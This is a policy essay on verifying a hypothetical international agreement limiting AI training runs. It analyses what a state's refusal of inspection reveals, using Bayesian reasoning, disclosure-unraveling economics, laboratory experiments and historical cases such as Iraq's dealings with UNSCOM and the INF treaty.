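# Menus of Disclosure Options for Inspected States, and What a Refusal Then Shows

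## What a refused inspection can and cannot show

The most direct way for states to check whether others are keeping an arms control agreement is to send inspectors. Governments have long resisted this because an inspector who comes to check one thing also sees others. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that inspections promised both assurance and a chance to spy. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. That year's treaty did not cover underground tests, the one category that needed intrusive checks.

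A menu of disclosure options is meant to ease that conflict. The agreement fixes in advance a list of ways for a state to answer a concern about its conduct, some of which reveal far less than full access would. Compliant states therefore lose many of their lawful grounds for refusing. Sometimes one can then infer that a state that still refuses probably has something to hide, but the conditions for that inference are stricter than they look.

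### A closed data center

Suppose the United States and China have signed the kind of agreement Daley uses as a test case. Each must declare in advance any AI training run above a set size, and may carry it out only under monitoring. (A training run is the long computation, on thousands of specialized chips, that produces an AI model.) No such agreement is in force. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a "super intelligence" dialogue (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026) and, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), to set up a channel for AI-related incidents. A draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would go much further by restricting the scale of training.

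Under the imagined agreement, one party has declared a large data center and listed its work as commercial AI services. The other party's analysts see from outside that the site has drawn close to full power, day and night, for ten weeks, which looks to them more like training than serving customers. Their government asks to send inspectors, and the host government refuses.

The government that refused is the inspected state, and the party that asked for the inspection is the verifier (in other agreements, the verifier may be an international body). The inspected state is a violator if the forbidden run took place and a compliant state if it did not. A company may have broken the rule without telling its government, but the inspected state either knows whether the run took place or can find out. The verifier can judge only from the power readings, its past dealings with that government, and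 the refusal.

The state may be hiding the run, or it may have an innocent reason to refuse, one that a compliant state could also have. Such reasons are easy to find in a data center because, as Daley points out, the same cluster of chips may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs. An inspector checking the size of one training run could learn how fast the country can mobilize its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work. Companies may also fear losing trade secrets. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives the example of American drug companies, which lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention for that reason.

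AI makes these worries sharper because its most valuable secrets are files. An inspector can't carry off a missile, but could take an AI model by copying its weights, the long list of numbers that training produces and that determines how the model behaves. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, suggest that a large model's weights may take up terabytes, and elsewhere they price a two-terabyte drive at $90. Training data and code are just as easy to copy and nearly as sensitive. Yet a verifier would want to examine the weights, data and code because they record what the chips did.

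The same government can refuse for either kind of reason at different times. Iraq had weapons of mass destruction in the early 1990s and none in the late 1990s, and Saddam Hussein appears to have kept up the ambiguity in both periods (Baliga and Sjöström, *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, 2008). When he told his inner circle that the weapons were gone, he rejected a suggestion to remove all doubt, because he thought the news would embolden his enemies. This case is difficult for any menu of disclosure options, because he wanted to hide his compliance, and even the most discreet proof would have revealed it.

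### How far a refusal should move the verifier

The verifier starts with a prior probability of violation, p. In the data center case this is the probability that it would give to a forbidden run after seeing the power readings but before asking to visit. It then needs two refusal rates: v, the share of violators that would refuse in this situation, and c, the share of compliant states that would. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the probability of violation after a refusal:

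P(violation, given refusal) = p·v / (p·v + (1 − p)·c)

The top of the fraction is the chance of meeting a violator that refuses. The bottom is the chance of meeting a refusal from anyone. The rule is easier to work with in odds, where the odds of violation are p divided by (1 − p):

odds after refusal = odds before refusal × (v / c)

So the strength of the evidence from a refusal depends only on the ratio v/c. Refusal rates of 90% and 30% make a refusal as informative as rates of 30% and 10% do. If the two kinds of state refuse equally often, the ratio is 1 and a refusal is no evidence either way, however suspicious it seems. The game theorist O'Neill (1991) applied the same rule to treaty verification in general in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*.

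Suppose the prior probability of violation is 10%, and that 90% of violators and 30% of compliant states would refuse inspectors. In 1,000 standoffs, there would be 100 violators, of which 90 refuse, and 900 compliant states, of which 270 refuse. Violators would then account for 90 of the 360 refusals, or 25%. A refusal therefore more than doubles the probability of violation, from 10% to 25%, but three out of four refusals still come from compliant states, because there are far more of them, even though each is much less likely to refuse.

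The figures are illustrative. No compute agreement is in force, so there is no record of such standoffs from which to estimate v and c, and a verifier would have to judge them. The relevant c is the refusal rate of compliant states with a site like this one, which is easily confused with the rate for compliant states in general. If the data center also does intelligence work, c may be far above 30%, and the refusal is then weaker evidence of a violation. Repeated refusals are also easy to overcount. A second refusal at the same site adds little to the first, because a compliant state protecting a military program will still be protecting it next month.

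In some settings c is as high as v. Baliga and Sjöström model a small power that decides whether to arm and whether to admit inspectors, and a big power that decides whether to attack. The inspectors never make mistakes and cost very little, yet the model always has an equilibrium (a pattern of behavior from which neither side gains by departing) in which the small power never reveals its capabilities, armed or not. A refusal in that equilibrium therefore gives no information about whether the small power is armed.

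Baker and colleagues observe that the parties to an agreement could define a failure to cooperate as a procedural violation, and could also presume that it indicates a substantive one, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. The refusal is directly observable, so establishing the procedural violation requires no probabilistic reasoning. The strength of the presumption about the training run depends on how much more likely a violator is to refuse than a compliant state.

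### Giving the state other ways to answer

One way to raise the ratio is to lower c by removing innocent reasons to refuse. States can remove some of these reasons long before any dispute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends building AI data centers apart from sensitive military installations, so that close monitoring exposes less. A menu can also lower c at the moment of the request.

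The menus draw on four kinds of option. Under full access, which the verifier requested in the example, inspectors may see the places, records and equipment they name, with nothing shielded. Under managed access, inspectors still visit, but the inspected state may cover or remove sensitive items if it addresses the concern in some other way.

Attestation does not require giving an inspector access to secrets. A device that the verifier has reason to trust, perhaps one built into the chips, produces a signed statement about what hardware is present or what it ran. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), such a statement could cover how much computation and data a training run used and how many parameters the model had, and could be the only thing that leaves the building. Showing that no forbidden run took place is harder, because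 the statements have to account for all or nearly all of the significant work the data center did.

The last kind, privacy-preserving proof, covers any method that shows compliance while withholding the underlying data. The purest form is a zero-knowledge proof, which proves mathematically that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. A more practical form is confidential recomputation, in which a secure facility reruns a random sample of the recorded work, compares the results with what the state declared, and releases little more than a pass or a fail. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that such methods are attractive because both sides can examine every byte of a program and confirm that it will pass on only what the check requires, which they cannot do with a human inspector's memory.

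These options vary a good deal in readiness, and a menu can include only those that work and that a rival government believes work. Harack describes a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic ran jointly inspected code on data that each side kept private. He also warns that confidential computing, the technology behind the demonstration, was never designed to withstand a determined attack by a great power. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, also find that the available mechanisms are at different stages of maturity.

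When a state is offered a menu of disclosure options, it refuses only if it declines every option. A state that keeps inspectors out but supplies an attestation has chosen a less revealing option rather than refused.

If the menu wins over nine in ten of the compliant states that used to refuse in the 1,000 standoffs, their refusal rate falls from 30% to 3%, and their refusals fall from 270 to 27. If 90 violators still refuse, they account for 90 of the 117 refusals, or 77%. The ratio v/c rises from 3 to 30.

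The prior still matters at the higher ratio, and two governments can read the same refusal differently without either being unreasonable:

| Probability of violation before the refusal | After a refusal, when v/c is 3 | After a refusal, when v/c is 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 23% |
| 10% | 25% | 77% |
| 50% | 75% | 97% |

If a state refuses a good menu of disclosure options, an analyst who initially thought a violation very unlikely should still doubt that one occurred, but an analyst who thought it as likely as not should be close to certain that it did.

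A 77% probability of violation also doesn't settle whether to accuse the state. O'Neill's rule for that decision weighs the value of accusing and of not accusing, both for a violator and for a compliant state. If a false accusation does three times as much damage as a missed violation, an accusation is worth making only when the probability of violation is above 75%. A verifier with those stakes should not accuse at 25% and would be only just justified in accusing at 77%. A verifier that doesn't accuse can still take the milder steps that Baker and colleagues list for ambiguous findings, which range from a request for clarification through a focused investigation to a temporary shutdown of the suspect chips.

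### What the 77% takes for granted

The calculation changed one number and held the others fixed. O'Neill calls this habit "myopic thinking" because it ignores that the other side behaves differently once the verification system changes.

The menu may also change the prior. If a better system deters cheating, the verifier knows that fewer states cheat and starts from a lower prior. Suppose the menu cuts the prior from 10% to 3%. A refusal then raises the probability of violation to about 48%, rather than 77%. After a refusal, the verifier is almost as unsure as it could be, but it is better off because there are fewer violations. This is the paradox in O'Neill's title, and it is a reason not to judge a menu by how strongly a refusal suggests a violation.

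The refusal rate of violators is the more serious worry. The 77% assumes that 90% of violators still refuse when the agreement offers them several new ways to answer. Some would, if every option were likely to expose them. But a violator that sees an option it can pass, such as an attestation from a device it has learned to fool, has good reason to accept it and look cooperative. In the example, once violators refuse less than 9% of the time, a refusal is weaker evidence of a violation than it was before there was a menu. If they refuse 5% of the time, the probability that a refusal comes from a violator is only 16%. The other 95% of violators have accepted one of the new options, where the verifier's only protection is the quality of the check.

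## When silence or partial disclosure gives a party away

The data center example assumed its refusal rates. Economists who study disclosure try to explain such rates by working out what a party with evidence will show when it knows that its audience will draw conclusions from anything it holds back. Their best-known result is that, under certain conditions, only the worst offender stays silent. A menu of disclosure options relies on a weaker version of that result. But the same reasoning creates a problem for the menu, because a verifier can draw conclusions from the option a state picks as well as from a refusal.

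### How silence unravels

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each worked out the argument in 1981 for sellers who know the quality of their products. In their model, which Dekel (2016) summarizes in *On Evidence in Games and Mechanism Design*, a seller wants buyers to think the quality is as high as possible and can prove any true claim about it, exact or vague.

The same reasoning applies to states. Suppose five countries have 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 units of undeclared AI computing. The verifier knows the five amounts but not which country has which. It will cut each country's allowance of imported chips by its best estimate of that country's undeclared computing, so every country wants a low estimate. Each country can prove its own amount at no cost, and none can prove anything false.

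If all five stay silent, the verifier's best estimate for each is the average, 20. The countries with 0 and 10 units do better by proving their amounts, and once they have done so the average among the silent countries rises:

| Countries still silent | Verifier's estimate for each | Countries that now gain by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 | 20 | 0 and 10 |
| 20, 30, 40 | 30 | 20 |
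| 30, 40 | 35 | 30 |
| 40 | 40 | none |

The country with 40 units never gains by disclosing, but by the end its silence identifies it. Economists call this process unraveling. It doesn't have to happen in stages, because a government that can follow the reasoning to its end will disclose at once.

In a dispute over a single forbidden training run, states are either compliant or in violation, so the process takes one step. Compliant states prove their compliance, and the verifier knows that any state still silent is a violator. In the formula for reading a refusal, c, the share of compliant states that refuse, is then zero, so a refusal proves a violation, however unlikely the verifier thought one beforehand.

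### What stops the process

Silence or partial disclosure gives a party away only under conditions that a real dispute may not meet. Disclosure must be free, and the verifier must know that every country holds evidence of its own amount. Countries must be unable to pass off false evidence, and all of them must want to move the verifier's estimate in the same direction. The verifier must also be as suspicious of silence as the reasoning warrants.

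Boyan Jovanovic (1982) and Robert Verrecchia (1983) studied what happens when disclosure itself causes a loss. Suppose that a country that proves its amount also exposes other secrets, worth 12 units to it. If all the countries start out silent, the country with 0 units still discloses, because it loses 12 by disclosing and would lose 20 by staying silent. The average among the silent countries rises to 25, so the country with 10 units also discloses, for a total loss of 22. The average is then 30. The country with 20 units would lose a total of 32 by disclosing, so it stays silent, and the process stops. The verifier can no longer tell whether a silent country has 20, 30 or 40 units.

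*Unraveling Privacy* (Peppet, 2011) describes a study of used-car auctions on eBay that fits this pattern. Photographs of a car's exterior are cheap to post and easy to check on delivery, so sellers post them, and buyers suspect a seller who does not. Sellers disclose less when disclosure costs more.

A menu works by reducing the harm that disclosure does to a compliant state, and unraveling can magnify the effect. When c fell from 30% to 3% in the earlier example, the probability of violation after a refusal rose from 25% to 77%. A compliant state that would accept a 25% probability may prefer to disclose when refusing would raise it to 77%, and each one that discloses makes refusal more incriminating for the others. A compliant state whose secrets no option protects is worse off, because it still refuses and the verifier now thinks it is probably a violator.

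Ronald Dye (1985) dropped a different condition, that everyone has evidence. In his model, as Dekel explains, a seller has perfect evidence with some probability and otherwise has none. Sellers with evidence of a poor product stay silent, and buyers can't distinguish them from sellers who have no evidence. Suppose there are ten countries, two at each of the five amounts, and one of each pair has no usable records. Countries with records of 0, 10 or 20 units disclose them. The two with records of 30 and 40 units stay silent, along with the five that have no records. These seven average about 24 units, only slightly more than the average of 20 for all ten countries, so the verifier learns little from silence. If only one country in ten lacked records, the average among the silent countries would be about 33.

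A party without evidence usually cannot prove that it has none. Peppet gives the example of a seller who cannot prove that he does not know how many oranges are in a sealed crate. An agreement can reduce this problem by requiring states to keep records of what their chips did, so that missing records are themselves a breach. A duty only to hand over existing records could discourage states from keeping them. Schudy and Utikal (2017), in *Does Imperfect Data Privacy Stop People from Collecting Personal Data?*, compared several privacy rules in a laboratory game in which participants could first acquire information about themselves. In theory, everyone will acquire the information if it stays private, and nobody will if they have to disclose it. Participants' behavior differed between these two rules in the predicted direction.

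Even when silence identifies a violator, it may not show how serious the violation was. Before the United States required nutrition labels, makers of low-fat salad dressings labeled them and makers of fattier ones did not. Alan Mathios, whose study Peppet recounts, attributed this to the lack of an obvious upper limit on fat content, which left shoppers unable to tell a fairly fatty dressing from a very fatty one. Similarly, a verifier might conclude from a refusal that a training run exceeded the size limit without learning by how much, although the right response could depend on that.

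The remaining conditions can fail too. A violator may be able to fool an attestation device, and a compliant state may not want to clear itself, as with Iraq in the late 1990s.

### How people behave in the laboratory

Unraveling also requires both sides to reason well. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a simple game in which senders could disclose private information to receivers or withhold it. Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not suspicious enough of what was missing. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average, and how much they withheld was strongly related to those beliefs. Their withholding looks more like a sensible response to a trusting audience than a failure of reasoning.

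*Privacy concerns, voluntary disclosure of information, and unraveling* (Benndorf, Kübler and Normann, 2013) reports an experiment in which 204 participants at the Technical University of Berlin played workers in groups of six. Each worker in a group had a different productivity. A worker could reveal this productivity and receive it as pay, minus a cost of 100 units, or conceal it and receive the average productivity of everyone in the group who concealed. A formula set the pay and no participants played employers, so no overly trusting employer could pay the workers who concealed more than their average productivity.

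Each group played 15 rounds, rotating among three sets of productivities. With perfect reasoning, one worker in six would reveal in one set, three in another and five in the third. For about two-thirds of the participants, the experimenters described productivity as the worker's health and revealing it as buying a health certificate. The others saw only a number and a choice between yes and no. Benndorf, in *Privacy and Economics*, the doctoral thesis that includes the experiment, gives these rates of revelation:

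| Workers who should reveal | Predicted rate | Observed, health version | Observed, neutral version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 6 | 17% | 19% | 18% |
| 3 of 6 | 50% | 36% | 45% |
| 5 of 6 | 83% | 53% | 62% |

Unraveling occurred but was incomplete. Workers rarely revealed when they should have concealed, but they made the opposite error more often. Among workers who would have gained by revealing, 34% concealed in the health version and 21% in the neutral version. No real health information was at stake, so the health description alone seems to have made workers more reluctant to reveal.

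The shortfall was largest among workers who needed the most steps of reasoning to see that they should reveal. In the set where five workers should reveal, the second-weakest worker had a productivity of 448 and the weakest had 200. If the four stronger workers reveal, the second-weakest earns 348 by revealing and 324 by concealing alongside the weakest. Only about a third of participants in this position revealed. Benndorf calculates that finding the better choice took five steps of reasoning, and regards limited depth of reasoning as the best simple explanation for the results in the neutral version.

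With perfect reasoning, only the weakest worker in that set would have stayed silent. The revelation rates for each position imply that in the health version only about a third of the silent workers were the weakest, so an observer who took silence as proof of the worst case would have been wrong about two times in three.

Some people also refuse for reasons unrelated to how they will look. In another experiment in the thesis, Benndorf and Normann offered participants money for personal data, which a large telecommunications company would use for marketing. Roughly five in six sold their data, and the rest refused, some of them even when offered up to €50. Nobody was looking for wrongdoing in the data, so these refusals were not evidence of guilt.

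Governments have staff who can follow five steps of reasoning and months in which to do it, so they should make mistakes of that kind less often than laboratory volunteers who earn about €11 for an hour. Benndorf adds that unraveling may go further outside the laboratory when people decide one after another, because they can then react to what others have disclosed instead of predicting it. States can often see whether other parties to an agreement have admitted inspectors.

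Other differences point the opposite way. Receivers in Jin and colleagues' game needed repeated feedback to become wary, and a verifier seldom gets any, since it may take years to find out whether a state that refused was cheating. A rival government may also start out hostile and read too much into silence, and experiments among people with no history of conflict are poorly suited to detect that error. The laboratory results give good reason to expect silent parties to be a mixed group, especially when the information feels private, but they can't be used to estimate how often a nuclear power with a secret military program would refuse.

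### When a state picks the less revealing option

Unraveling applies to partial disclosure as well as to silence. Peppet describes car insurers that give discounts to drivers who accept a monitor recording how far and how fast they drive. Some offer discounts for devices that also record location and seat-belt use. Once enough drivers accept the fuller device, an insurer may wonder about those who accept only the basic one. An executive at a company installing iris scanners across the Mexican city of Leon expected everyone to enroll eventually, because "opting out actually puts more of a flag on you."

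A menu of disclosure options has the same grades. In the 1,000 standoffs of the earlier example, 630 of the 900 compliant states would admit inspectors. Suppose those 630 still choose full access, which burdens them little and clears them completely, and 243 of the other 270 compliant states choose attestation. Suppose also that 45 of the 100 violators choose attestation in the hope of fooling the device. Violators then make up 45 of the 288 states that choose attestation, so choosing it raises the probability that a state is a violator from 10% to 16% before the device reports anything.

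Some compliant states will want to escape this suspicion, and those with the least to protect can most easily do so by switching to full access. If 143 of them switch, violators make up 45 of the remaining 145 states, or 31%, and the other 100 compliant states come under more pressure to switch too. Eventually full access may be the only choice that arouses no suspicion. States with serious secrets would then be little better off than before the menu existed.

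How far this suspicion survives depends on the quality of the check. Let q be the violator's pass rate, the probability that the check wrongly clears a violator who accepts the option. Let α be the false alarm rate, the probability that it wrongly finds a compliant state in violation. For a state that chooses attestation and passes:

odds after a pass = odds before × (share of violators choosing it / share of compliant states choosing it) × (q / (1 − α))

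In the example, 45% of violators and 27% of compliant states choose attestation, so the choice alone multiplies the odds of violation by about 1.7. If there are no false alarms and q is 10%, the device wrongly clears an average of 4.5 violators along with the 243 compliant states, and the probability of violation after a pass is about 2%. If q is 80% instead, the device clears an average of 36 violators and the probability is 13%, so a state that passes this weak check is more suspect than it was before the dispute, when the probability was 10%.

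A good check on attestations removes most of the stigma of choosing that option, because a violator then gains little by choosing it. If the check is weak, a verifier has good reason to distrust the states that prefer attestation, including the honest ones, and the wording of an agreement cannot change that.

### When the verifier also sets the terms

A state may also withhold information because of what the other side will demand once it knows the facts. Suppose one government proposes a cut in permitted computing, and a second can accept it or keep the existing limit. The second government would most like a cut of 10 units, and finds a cut of 20 exactly as bad as no cut. If it proves this, the first government, which wants the largest cut it can get, will propose 20. The second is then no better off than if the talks had failed, so it has reason to keep the first government uncertain about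 its preferences.

Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024) analyze games of this kind in *From Design to Disclosure*. They assume that the informed party never strictly gains by revealing everything, and that payoffs and prior beliefs vary smoothly. They also assume that every statement the party could make has a worst-case type, one that any party able to make the statement would rather not be mistaken for. Under these conditions, unraveling is only one of many possible outcomes, which range from full disclosure through partial disclosure to none. Any payoffs that the informed party could achieve by committing in advance to a disclosure rule can also arise, at least approximately, when it discloses voluntarily.

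In a pure dispute about compliance, a compliant state gains from proving its compliance if that averts sanctions, so this result does not fit. It fits much better with other facts that inspectors may see, such as how much computing power a country has or how tight a limit its companies could bear, which a rival could use to demand more. Full access reveals both kinds of information together, so a compliant state might stay silent about its compliance to protect the other facts.

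*Voluntary Disclosure and Personalized Pricing* (Ali, Lewis and Vasserman, 2019) distinguishes simple evidence, which lets a consumer reveal everything or nothing, from rich evidence, which lets a consumer reveal part of the truth. Simple evidence is enough to help consumers when sellers compete, but when there is only one seller, consumers need rich evidence to gain anything.

Suppose buyers' values for a product are spread evenly between $0 and $100, and the product costs nothing to make. With no information about buyers, a monopolist does best by charging $50. A buyer who proves that he values the product at $40 will face a price of $40 and gain nothing. But if all buyers with values below $50 prove only that their values are below $50, the monopolist's best price for them is $25, and the $40 buyer gains $15. Buyers with values above $50 still pay $50, so nobody is worse off.

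Like a customer with only one seller, an inspected state usually cannot take its evidence to another verifier that offers better terms. Attestation limited to the disputed training run is a form of rich evidence that lets a compliant state answer the accusation while keeping the rival unsure about its wider capabilities. The parties can help by agreeing in advance what follows a successful check, so that the verifier cannot respond to disclosure with new demands. A later experiment in Benndorf's thesis shows why this matters. Participants playing employers bid less competitively for workers who had revealed their productivity, so fewer workers had an incentive to reveal it.

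### Keeping the choice from counting against a state

Several rules could protect a state that chooses a less revealing option. The most direct would give all options equal legal status and forbid anyone to treat the choice among them as evidence. Peppet calls such provisions "don't use" rules and considers them the most promising legal limit on unraveling. His main example is the US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, which bars insurers from using genetic information even when a customer with good results wants to volunteer them. Congress considered the law for more than a decade, and many doubted that regulators could fully enforce it.

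An international inspectorate could follow a rule that its formal findings treat every disclosure option equally. A rival government's analysts would still notice which option the state had chosen, and nobody could check their conclusions. Equal status therefore protects a state from penalties better than from suspicion. The rule also requires the inspectorate to ignore some evidence whenever violators favor one option, although the loss is small if the check is strong.

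Forbidding the verifier to ask for more than a state has offered would give limited protection, because other states could still volunteer more. One of Peppet's students found that a classmate was telling interviewers she did not want children in the next five years. Employers did not need to ask, and the other women felt pressure to say something similar. A state with an empty data center could invite inspectors in unprompted, which would cast suspicion on every state that had chosen attestation.

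Secrecy about the choice would also have to bind states that want to reveal which option they chose. US rules on bank examinations similarly forbid both banks and examiners to discuss results publicly, even good ones, because customers would otherwise desert any bank that kept quiet. On this model, an inspectorate would report only whether the state had resolved the concern, without naming the option used, and the state could say nothing more.

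A party's choice may become known even when it is meant to stay secret. Some American colleges promise to ignore applicants' financial need, but Peppet describes how they can still favor richer students by admitting more of those who apply early, since applicants who need aid tend to wait and compare offers. A visit by inspectors is much harder to conceal than an attestation, and if rival governments carry out the checks, there is no third party to keep the choice secret from them.

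A technical variant makes fuller disclosure impossible. Peppet mentions a proposal that presidents keep encrypted diaries they cannot open while they live, so that the public could conclude nothing from a failure to release them. Designers could similarly seal a data center's logs so that even its owner could release only the agreed summary. Withholding the full logs would then raise no suspicion, but refusing to let inspectors into the building still could.

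If a rule assigns the option, the state makes no choice for others to interpret. This also stops a violator from picking the check it can beat. A violator that can beat only one of three checks always passes if it may choose, but passes only a third of the time if the parties draw lots. But a compliant state may draw the option that exposes what it needs to protect, and then refuse. Michael Fishman and Kathleen Hagerty (1990) studied a related problem, in which a seller has several pieces of evidence and can show only one. According to Dekel, they found that limiting the seller's discretion improves some equilibria, but that in others leaving the seller free is better. Assigning options by type of site, before any dispute arises, would avoid some of the bad matches that a lottery produces, but it would give states an incentive to describe ordinary commercial sites as sensitive.

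The parties could instead make attestation the normal first response for everyone. If 600 of the 630 compliant states that would have admitted inspectors used it too, violators would make up 45 of the 888 states choosing attestation, or 5%, rather than 16%. Choosing it would then be a mild sign of compliance. Something similar may happen in American college admissions, where more than 700 institutions let applicants decide whether to submit their scores on the SAT, a standardized test. A study of about 3,000 applicants, which Peppet cites, found that women and African Americans were more likely to withhold scores, even reasonably good ones. The study suggested that withholding had become normal in these groups because they shared a view of the test as unfair. States with little to protect would likewise have to use attestation even when admitting inspectors would clear them more convincingly.

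## Why a compliant state might refuse

The case for treating a refusal as a sign of guilt rests on four premises:

1. Every compliant state can use at least one option on the menu at an acceptable cost.
2. No violator can expect to pass any option.
3. The inspected state trusts the options to reveal only what the agreement says they will.
4. The verifier knows that all this is true.

Therefore, a state that declines every option is probably a violator.

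If the premises always held, every compliant state would answer, and a refusal would prove a violation. Real agreements will fall short of that, and even a small shortfall makes a refusal much weaker evidence. Suppose again that 10% of states are violators and that 90% of violators refuse. If one compliant state in ten has a reason to refuse that no option removes, 1,000 standoffs produce 90 refusals from violators and 90 from compliant states. A state that refuses is then as likely to be compliant as to be a violator.

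Whether violators can pass depends on the quality of the checks. The other premises depend on what compliant states fear and what the verifier knows of those fears. The best-documented test of these other premises is Iraq's dispute with the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), which the Security Council created in 1991 to rid the country of chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. *Non-Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Zanders, Hart and colleagues, 2003) describes how UNSCOM's work grew from checking Iraq's declarations into searching for what Iraq had left out.

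### Secrets unrelated to the accusation

A compliant state most often refuses because an answer would expose something else. In 1998 Brazil accused Canada of unfairly subsidizing its aircraft industry. Carnegie and Carson write in *Secrets in Global Governance* that the Canadian government had information that could have helped clear Canada but withheld much of it, which made the country look guiltier. They attribute such decisions to the harm others could do with the information. For example, a competitor that learns a manufacturer's costs can undercut its bids.

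One proposed remedy for leaks is an international organization that can receive sensitive evidence, act on it and keep it from everyone else. This protects a company from its competitors, but the verifier still sees the state's secrets. A privacy-preserving proof can hide them from the verifier too. A menu of disclosure options can remove the fear of leaks more completely than any other innocent reason for refusing.

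A government that refuses a broad inspection may accept a narrower one, even one that involves no cryptography. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated a ban on land-based intermediate-range missiles. Coe and Vaynman (2019) recount in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the United States first proposed inspections of missile facilities at any time and place. It then decided that it could not accept such inspections itself, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology, radar and industrial processes. American officials later devised a sensor for a single production plant that would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type, without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles. The Soviet leadership also came to think that inspections posed less risk than its military had claimed, and the two countries signed the treaty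 in 1987.

### Information that helps an attacker

Coe and Vaynman are mainly concerned with a more dangerous kind of leak, in which checking a state's compliance also teaches the verifier how to defeat it. Their model sets a floor and a ceiling on monitoring. The floor comes from the temptation to cheat. Leaving aside the discount on future payoffs, a state will keep an agreement not to arm if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

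Here τ is the probability that monitoring detects a secret attempt to arm, and λ is the probability that the attempt succeeds in a given period. S is the benefit of the agreement, which the state loses if the attempt comes to light, either through monitoring or because it succeeds. G is the gain from having the weapons, and k is the cost of trying to get them. If λ is 10%, S is 10, G is 65 and k is 1, monitoring must detect at least half of all attempts to deter an attempt.

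A compliant state can safely grant only so much access. Beyond some ceiling, the verifier would learn so much about the state's weaknesses that it would do better to attack than to keep the agreement. An agreement is possible only if this ceiling is at least as high as the floor, the least access that would detect enough cheating. If inspectors can detect half of all attempts to cheat only by going where they would also learn how to win a war, a compliant state will keep them out. The less revealing options on a menu are meant to raise the ceiling by detecting as much while exposing less.

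How well a menu of disclosure options works depends on what else is at the site. Between the world wars, the British Admiralty opposed inspections because they would have revealed to foreign governments that some British stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low. A proof that the stocks were below an agreed limit would have kept that secret, because it would not have shown how far below they were.

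Iraq was a harder case. Its Special Security Organization was responsible for both hiding weapons programs and protecting Saddam Hussein. Inspectors needed to visit its offices and question its staff to confirm that the programs had ended, but doing so would also have shown them how he was protected. At the time, the United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved his palaces or this organization. Attestation could not have replaced those visits, because much of the evidence was in paper files and people's memories. A state accused of running a secret data center would have a similar problem, since devices in its declared data centers can't show that no others exist.

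### Keeping rivals guessing

A state with no unrelated secrets may still refuse because it wants to hide its compliance. In the model by Baliga and Sjöström, a small power faces a big power that may be a dove, a hawk or an opportunist. Doves do not want to attack, hawks attack whether or not the small power is armed, and weapons deter opportunists. Suppose the big power has a 30% chance of being a dove, a 20% chance of being a hawk and a 50% chance of being an opportunist. A small power known to be unarmed then has a 70% chance of being attacked, and one known to be armed has a 20% chance. An unarmed state therefore gains from doubt about whether it is armed if that doubt deters some opportunists.

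Unraveling would normally defeat this strategy, because armed states would reveal their weapons and silence would identify the unarmed ones. Baliga and Sjöström's model adds a small probability that the small power's leader is the kind who might share weapons with terrorists. A leader who reveals weapons may look like that kind and provoke the attack he hoped to deter, so armed and unarmed states can both prefer silence.

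The same model has another equilibrium, in which the small power admits inspectors only if it is armed. A refusal then proves that it is unarmed, the opposite of what the argument for menus predicts. This equilibrium is unlikely under an agreement that punishes states for having the weapons, but it shows that a refusal can be evidence of compliance when states fear looking weak more than looking guilty.

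Forcing a state to end doubt about its capabilities can also backfire. When the small power in the model cannot hide its capabilities, it always tries to arm, because it has no other way to deter opportunists. If doubt deters enough of them, it may not try to arm. This result holds only if weapons are cheap enough that the small power would seek them in full view. If they cost more, the big power gains nothing from letting the doubt remain.

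Better cryptography doesn't help a state that wants to keep others unsure whether it has complied, because compliance is the one fact a zero-knowledge proof would reveal. A perfect proof would remove the uncertainty that an inspector's report might leave.

Giving the result only to the verifier might help if the state wants to mislead someone else. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* models a country with one rival that would attack if the country were weak and another that would attack if it were becoming strong. The country might gladly reassure the second rival in private. But if that rival then lifted sanctions or withdrew its forces, the first rival could guess why.

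How much doubt a proof removes also depends on the rule. Proof that a state has kept a complete ban shows that it has none of the banned weapons, but proof that its largest AI training run stayed below a limit does not show how large that run was or what else its chips can do. *Strategic Uncertainty As a Cause of War* (Meirowitz and Sartori, 2008) finds that states have an incentive to keep each other guessing about their exact military capacity, even though this creates a risk of war. A limit that leaves room for such guessing should therefore meet less resistance than a ban.

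Iraq before 2003 is the standard example of deliberate ambiguity, but the evidence is mixed. Saddam Hussein reportedly said that removing all doubt would embolden his enemies, which supports the view that the ambiguity was deliberate. Coe and Vaynman, relying on Gregory Koblentz's later research in captured Iraqi records, reject the common explanation that he wanted to deter Iran. They cite recordings in which he and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime from within.

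The pattern of obstruction also fits Saddam Hussein's fear for his safety better than a wish only to create doubt about weapons, which would have given him no special reason to protect his palaces and bodyguards. Before some inspections, senior Iraqis ordered the site to be cleaned, and American officials later cited intercepts of such orders as evidence of a cover-up. According to War on the Rocks' *The Iraq War's Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood*, Iraqi records show that the government feared a false positive from the residue of a long-defunct program. A government that wanted its enemies to suspect it of having weapons would have had less reason to worry about a false positive.

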